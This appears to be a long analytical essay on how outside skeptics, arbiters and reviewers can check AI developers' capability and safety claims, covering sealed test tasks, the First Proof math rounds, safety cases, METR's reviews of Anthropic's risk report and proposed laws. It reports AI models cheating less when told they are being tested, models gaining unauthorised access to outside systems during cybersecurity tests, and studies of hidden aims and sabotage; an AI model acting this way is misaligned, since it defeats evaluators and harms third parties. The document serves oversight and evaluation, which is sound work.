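One way to look for the effect is to tell the model it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. They chose this line because it had seemed the most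 revealing in earlier experiments.

A skeptic could add such a line to half of the runs in any test of conduct. A large difference between the two halves would show that the model's good behaviour depends partly on what it believes about its situation. If there were no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model may have recognised the test both with and without the line. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined whether four models could distinguish an evaluation from real use, as well as whether they would sabotage safety research.

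Skeptics can make their items harder to recognise as tests by using real work. A folder of a plumber's receipts looks more like an ordinary job than a riddle about a car wash does.

### What a skeptic can leave out

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI's critics leave out their unsuccessful attempts, but it's easy to work out how much the usual habits could distort a result.

A skeptic can reword a question until the model gets it wrong. A model that misreads one wording in 25 will misread at least one of 30 wordings 71% of the time. Readers who see only the last version will assume it was the obvious way to ask. Instead, someone else could write five wordings before the test, and the skeptic could report the results for all of them.

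Stopping at the first failure also exaggerates the failure rate. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time, and each skeptic tries items until one fails, then reports one failure out of however many tries it took. The reported rates will average about 8%, because a few skeptics get an early failure and report perhaps one in three. To correct this, the skeptic can continue to the third failure and calculate the rate from only the tries before it. On average, this gives the true 2%.

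A skeptic may also test an old or free version of a model and describe the result as a failure of "AI". That can be reasonable if the claim is about what most people use, but the skeptic has to give the version and date. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether it has already fixed the problem.

### Sealing the tasks before the run

A skeptic can prove that the tasks didn't change without showing them to anyone in advance. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the string is 64 characters long. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to make another file with the same string.

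In the bookkeeping test, the skeptic puts the 30 tasks and their answers in a file and publishes the file's fingerprint before the run. Afterwards, the skeptic publishes the file so that anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. If the file is short, the skeptic should add a long random number to it. Otherwise, the developer could guess the contents and check each guess against the fingerprint, which would take at most two guesses if the file contained only "yes" or "no".

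Publishing a fingerprint of the test list takes almost no effort, but it proves only that the file has not changed since then. A skeptic could publish fingerprints of 20 lists and reveal the one on which the agent did worst, or refuse to reveal a list that the agent passed. The arbiter should therefore accept only one fingerprint and keep a copy of the file.

Sealing can also let the developer object to unfair tasks without giving it time to train on them. The arbiter can run the agent on the sealed tasks, then show both sides the tasks without the agent's answers. Both sides make their objections and the arbiter rules on them before anyone sees how the agent did, so neither side knows which objections would help it.

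That order depends on the developer not being able to see the agent's answers, but most leading models run on their developers' own computers.

### One run on a version that stays the same

The developer of a hosted model receives every task as soon as someone sends it. A developer that recognises the arbiter's account could give it more computing power or a better version of the model. Using an ordinary paid account in an unfamiliar name makes this harder and costs very little, although submitting 30 sets of financial accounts in one evening might attract attention.

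Even if the developer doesn't recognise the skeptic's account, it can still record the tasks, so the skeptic shouldn't reuse them on that developer's later models. Some services promise not to record what users send, but outsiders have to trust that promise.

Having a neutral host run a copy of the model on its own computers prevents both advance preparation and selective reporting. This is easy with a model that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model would have to give the host its most valuable file, the model's weights, and few developers would do that to settle a dispute about test records.

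Running each task once stops both sides from choosing among several attempts. It also makes the results noisier, particularly when there are few tasks. The two sides need to agree on how to handle crashes before the run begins, or they will argue about which failures justify another attempt.

Scores also depend on which version of a model is tested. An early version of OpenAI's o3, run with a lot of computing power, scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The version released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, though part of the difference came from changes to the set of problems. The two sides should name a dated version and agree that the developer will keep it available until the test is over. Even then, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results come out, and nobody outside the company can confirm that a hosted model hasn't changed under the same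 name.

### Logs from both sides

OpenAI's release of mathematical results on October 6, 2026 shows why logs matter for successes too. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model. OpenAI says 63% of the 372 are full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. That is still an extraordinary achievement, and knowing how many problems were tried makes it much easier to interpret. But only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much the effort varied between problems.

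In a dispute, both sides could send all their requests through software that the arbiter controls, as participants did in the DEF CON bounty. Storing the log of requests costs little, but reading it takes time, and somebody may have to remove customers' details before publishing it.

The log won't include a skeptic's practice on a private account or the developer's earlier internal tests. Unlogged practice does little harm if the skeptic then seals 30 tasks and all 30 count, since the practice only helped the skeptic choose what to test. But if the skeptic can publish a single failure from practice, it does a lot of harm.

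### Ten questions from working mathematicians

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tried most of these remedies in three rounds since February 2026. The organisers doubted that contest questions showed whether AI could do research, though they didn't set out to prove that it would fail. They collected questions that mathematicians had met in their own work and solved without publishing the answers, so no model could have memorised the solutions. CRUX's shadow evaluations used unpublished papers for the same reason.

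| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the models | Anyone | The organisers | The organisers |
| Judging | Informal discussion | Referees, one verdict per solution | Referees, separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Solved by at least one system | At least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
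| Solved by the best system | — | 7 | 9 |
| Solved by OpenAI's model alone | — | 5 | 7 |

In the first round, the organisers published ten questions and posted the answers in encrypted form, to be unlocked about a week later. Like a fingerprint, the encryption prevented the authors from changing their answers after seeing what the models produced. Anyone could attempt the questions in the meantime, and the organisers asked for complete transcripts.

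Abouzaid and colleagues had already tried about 20 candidate questions on leading models, once each. They turned off the setting that lets companies train on users' chats, but they note that Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. The companies therefore had some of the questions before the public did, though not the answers.

OpenAI entered attempts by an unreleased model. The company first thought that six were probably correct, then conceded that one of those was wrong. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts, and they sometimes suggested what the model should try next. Google DeepMind entered a research agent called Aletheia. Most of the experts DeepMind consulted accepted six of the agent's solutions, but they disagreed about one of them.

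The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models. According to Harvard University, the entries together did better than that, but some were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases nobody could tell how much humans had helped. Publishing the questions let anyone take part, but it also meant that nobody could be sure how participants had produced their solutions.

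### What the referees had to decide

For the second round, the organisers ran all the tests themselves and published the logs. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself and three scaffolds from universities. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), every system had to use publicly available models, work without human help, and finish within 24 hours.

This time the authors tried out their problems through a service that promised to keep no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so they left it out. The models they tried solved none of the final ten problems, so the scores don't estimate how often AI can solve an ordinary research problem of this length. They don't suit a school grade either, although Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave them one.

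Thirty expert referees judged the solutions, which carried random animal names to hide which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To distinguish minor revisions from major ones, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the result.

The rules put correctness above honesty about sources, which produced some odd verdicts. Richard Schwartz set a problem similar to one he had solved in a published paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them never cited him. One copied parts of the argument almost line by line, including the labels. A journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately, but it passed because the mathematics was right.

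Another problem was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. The human authors could prove it only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The scaffold ProofCouncil did not find their method but proved other cases, including one family that seemed to be new, and also passed. Neither answer was complete. In a less friendly dispute, an arbiter would need to decide beforehand how much of an open-ended question a solution has to answer.

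A timing fault also corrupted at least four of the calls made by Princeton's scaffold. A technical fault left ProofCouncil with a blank on one problem, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but a losing developer would ask about it.

The organisers also took unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. They spent the money on creating problems and judging solutions, and paid none of it to the editorial board. Unlike FrontierMath's funder, the donors didn't get the solutions in advance, and the problem authors had agreed not to work for AI companies during the project.

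### The third round

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Siege, a scaffold from Anthropic. For this batch, the organisers scored attribution separately from correctness, so a correct proof with poor citations could get credit for correctness but lose marks for attribution. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

They also began to deduct points for wrong answers, and Siege left some problems blank. If a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

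First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and Astra alone solved seven for $36. Ten problems are too few to separate the two systems very well, because a system with a 70% chance of solving each problem would solve nine or more about 15% of the time. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution, a result much harder to attribute to luck.

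ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, but the October problems were new and may have been easier, which could explain some of the improvement. The organisers could check this by giving the June systems the October problems. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems in June cost only $117.

Although the organisers were in charge, the closed models ran on their developers' computers. In the second round, entrants also supplied any API keys (codes that identify a paying account) that their systems needed. OpenAI could have recognised the requests if it had supplied the key for its own model. Nothing suggests that it treated them differently, and the organisers call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". The organisers could remove some of the remaining doubt by buying access under another name.

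## Safety verdicts when doubters examine a developer's evidence

No list of passed tests can show that a model won't cause a disaster, although ten mathematics problems can show that one system is probably better than another. Suppose a company gives an agent ten million tasks a year and wants less than a 1% chance of any catastrophic action in that year. The rate of such actions then has to be below one in a billion tasks. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion random tasks without a catastrophe, or 300 years of use. A skeptic whose tasks were 20 times as likely to expose the problem would still need 150 million. Testers also can't let a real catastrophe happen, so they have to use imitations, which the model may recognise.

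Serious safety claims rest on arguments as well as tests. Skeptics need to be free to choose which step of the argument to examine, because a developer would probably pick one it has already checked.

### How to attack a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

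A safety case is not much use if its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they already assumed the aircraft was safe.

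A reviewer can attack a safety case by naming a condition under which it would fail and checking whether that condition holds. Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping agent claims that it will never send a client's money to a thief. The developer argues that the agent can pay only accounts on an approved list, and cites 500 failed attempts to make it pay other accounts. The reviewer can accept all 500 results and still ask who can change the list. If the agent updates a supplier's bank details whenever it gets an email about them, a thief can get an account onto the list by sending a convincing email. Another 500 attempts of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this, because they test only accounts that aren't on the list.

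Anthropic had a gap of this sort. From May 2025 it used filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't cover its chats with contractors until April 2026. Bounty hunters couldn't have found the gap by attacking the public product.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case. One section, on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. A third is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

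The section also lists reasons the argument might fail, and a skeptic could start with any of them. Models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger. Some misalignment might appear only in certain situations and be harder to find than Anthropic expects. The section also includes a review by Claude, but a model reviewing its own developer's case is the kind of evaluator that Murty and colleagues warned about.

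### METR's October review

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They could choose which claims to challenge, although Anthropic had selected the evidence.

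Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions. Readers can't normally tell whether a right to veto has affected what they see, since a vetoed review never appears, but the criticism here is harsh enough to suggest that it didn't.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

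The reason for a safety verdict matters more than the verdict itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable enough, to be misaligned and to get past the safeguards, and that the chances of these are 1%, 20% and 50%. The risk is then 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. A verdict of "low" that depends on limited capabilities can therefore go out of date with the next model. It also depends on tests of dangerous abilities, where the developer benefits if the model scores poorly.

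METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of such automation, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. A reviewer without independent evidence would have had to either endorse a bad argument or reject a claim that was probably true.

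After that review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the October review. The company may not disagree with much of the review, since it had already raised its own risk estimate from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

### What the public couldn't see

The internal version of the August report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR couldn't show the public the examples, but it could say that they made the monitoring look weaker. Reviewers should at least be allowed to disclose whether withheld evidence makes their assessment more or less favorable.

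On October 15, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced better terms for future work. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material, and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

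Even with much better access, a reviewer may be unable to publish most of what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

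In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much the public report's wording mattered. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The version METR read gave a central estimate just below two. It described this estimate as more likely to be too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

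If the error in the estimate of 1.97 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true factor is above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would reduce that chance, though not to nearly zero. A developer and a reviewer who agree on a threshold should therefore also agree on how sure they must be that the developer is below it.

### Six people and 481 million transcripts

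Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose a problem before the outsider sees it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

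Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Simple checks flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as bad. Six people, each reading one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours each working day, would need almost 13 years to finish, so reviewers have to rely on samples and on software, some of which the developer built.

METR could still choose well by drawing a few hundred transcripts at random from those the first scan did not flag, and picking a few hundred more from places where it suspects trouble. As with the bookkeeping tasks, the random sample would help estimate how much the scan had missed, while the targeted sample would be more likely to contain something serious.

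### Who picks and pays the reviewer

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, doesn't meet that standard very well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source existed yet.

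METR's independence is also in dispute. The blogger SE Gyges points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its access. The October terms removed the veto but didn't make the access permanent. METR may now find it easier to pay for more staff, since it has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

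METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in its May, October and November reviews. A captured reviewer would have done the same, so METR's reasons are better evidence of its independence than its verdicts are. It called the evidence "far from adequate", which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are hired strongly affects what they report. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had their work randomly checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

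Banning payment for good results wouldn't be enough, because an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in October. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Developers could instead pay into a fund and let someone else choose the reviewers, including at least one who has publicly doubted the claim being reviewed.

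### Testers without an invitation

Many of the people who find failures have no contract with the developer. Their main problem is legal, because developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who tests safeguards in good faith can therefore lose an account or face a lawsuit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for testing and disclosure, or suspend their accounts. One difficulty is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. The paper suggests that developers could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. An outside body would also prevent a developer from protecting only the researchers it likes.

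*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) added a standard form for reporting flaws and a system for passing reports to every company affected, since a jailbreak for one model may work on others. A safe harbour helps with flaws that an outsider can find through an ordinary account. It wouldn't have helped anyone discover the unfiltered contractor chats, so independent testers can't replace reviewers who have access to internal records.

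### Outside review in law

By early December 2026, three major bills to regulate the most advanced models were before the US Congress, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Six countries and ten companies signed a much weaker declaration on November 9 (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

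| Proposal | Who examines the model | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government could block release or limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
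| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay | The government could block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | The signers would share alerts about serious incidents |

The SAFE AI Act, which its three sponsors first outlined in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), is the best fit for the kind of risk that METR reviewed. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Anthropic argues in its report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Model 2, one of the models in the report, is an internal model that Anthropic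 doesn't plan to release, so a rule that takes effect only at release would not apply to it.

A different advantage of requiring approval is that the developer has to persuade the regulator, so missing evidence counts against the developer. Under a rule about imminent risk, the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, so missing evidence helps the developer. METR's October verdict would be awkward under either rule, because METR found that the risk was probably low but couldn't confidently rule out misalignment from the evidence. The phrase "where appropriate" lets a signer avoid this problem by deciding that a particular model needs no outside test.

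Approval also depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, noted that such a requirement can be no stronger than the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggested that with about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. Private auditors may be in place first, though, because the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire some.

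A law could reserve some of the official evaluator's time, perhaps a fifth, for questions from outside skeptics. As with challenge inspections for chemical weapons, the evaluator would have to investigate a question unless a panel quickly rejected it as frivolous. None of these arrangements requires the evaluator to be a skeptic.

### Secrecy, cost and delay

Developers have good reasons to object to some of this scrutiny. Details of how a safeguard fails could help someone make a weapon, and rivals could benefit from learning how a company trains its models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of the technology industry group NetChoice, who warned that mandatory audits could endanger trade secrets and private records.

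Showing the evidence to a few people who must keep it secret reduces the danger, but everyone else has to trust them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of redacted records. The nearest substitute is to give the same records to two reviewers with opposite expectations and publish the findings they agree on. If a known doubter and a known optimist both say that the hidden evidence makes the monitoring look weaker, readers can believe them without seeing the transcripts.

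Delay is harder to avoid. The August report covered models up to July 15, and METR's review of its misalignment section came out 97 days later. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government's emergency powers to stop a model would start much sooner. Reviewers can save time by examining the general argument while a model is still in training, then checking only the latest measurements and any changes before the company uses it. This also costs less than starting again for every model. But a developer that makes a large, unexpected advance must still choose between waiting for a new review and using a model that nobody outside the company has checked.

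### The skeptic whom nothing would satisfy

A developer may also suspect that a skeptic would call the model unsafe whatever the records showed. To check this, the skeptic can write down, before seeing the records, which findings would change their estimate of risk and by how much.

The answers have to be consistent. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk at 5% and sees a 10% chance that the monitoring records contain something alarming, which would raise the estimate to 14%. Clean records must then lower it to 4%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 5% (0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4%). A skeptic can't consistently say that alarming records would raise the estimate but clean ones wouldn't lower it. Someone who says that neither would change the estimate is consistent, but has no reason to read the records and shouldn't be one of the reviewers.

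Clean records lower the estimate by only one point in this example, so a skeptic who is still worried afterwards isn't necessarily being stubborn.

Skeptics can also reasonably object that present methods couldn't find the problem even if it existed. Researchers can test that objection by training models with hidden aims and asking people to discover them. Anthropic ran such an exercise with four teams in 2025. The three that could study the model's internals and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The sample is small, but the result supports reviewers who say they need more access than an ordinary user has.

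If reviewers put the chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden aim at 5%, and they would catch 90% of such aims, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 0.5%. If they would catch only half, it should fall to about 2.6%. A skeptic and a developer who disagree about what a clean review shows may therefore be disagreeing about the catch rate, which they can plan an experiment to measure. The skeptic could design the hidden aims planted for that experiment, as with planted flaws in a bounty.

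Some doubters change their minds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports, provided that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst. A reviewer with access can check that condition.

The developer should also state which findings would lead it to withdraw its claim. If the skeptic's list names the exact records to inspect, the developer could tidy those and neglect the rest. To prevent this, the skeptic can publish the general conditions and give the arbiter a sealed list of the records.
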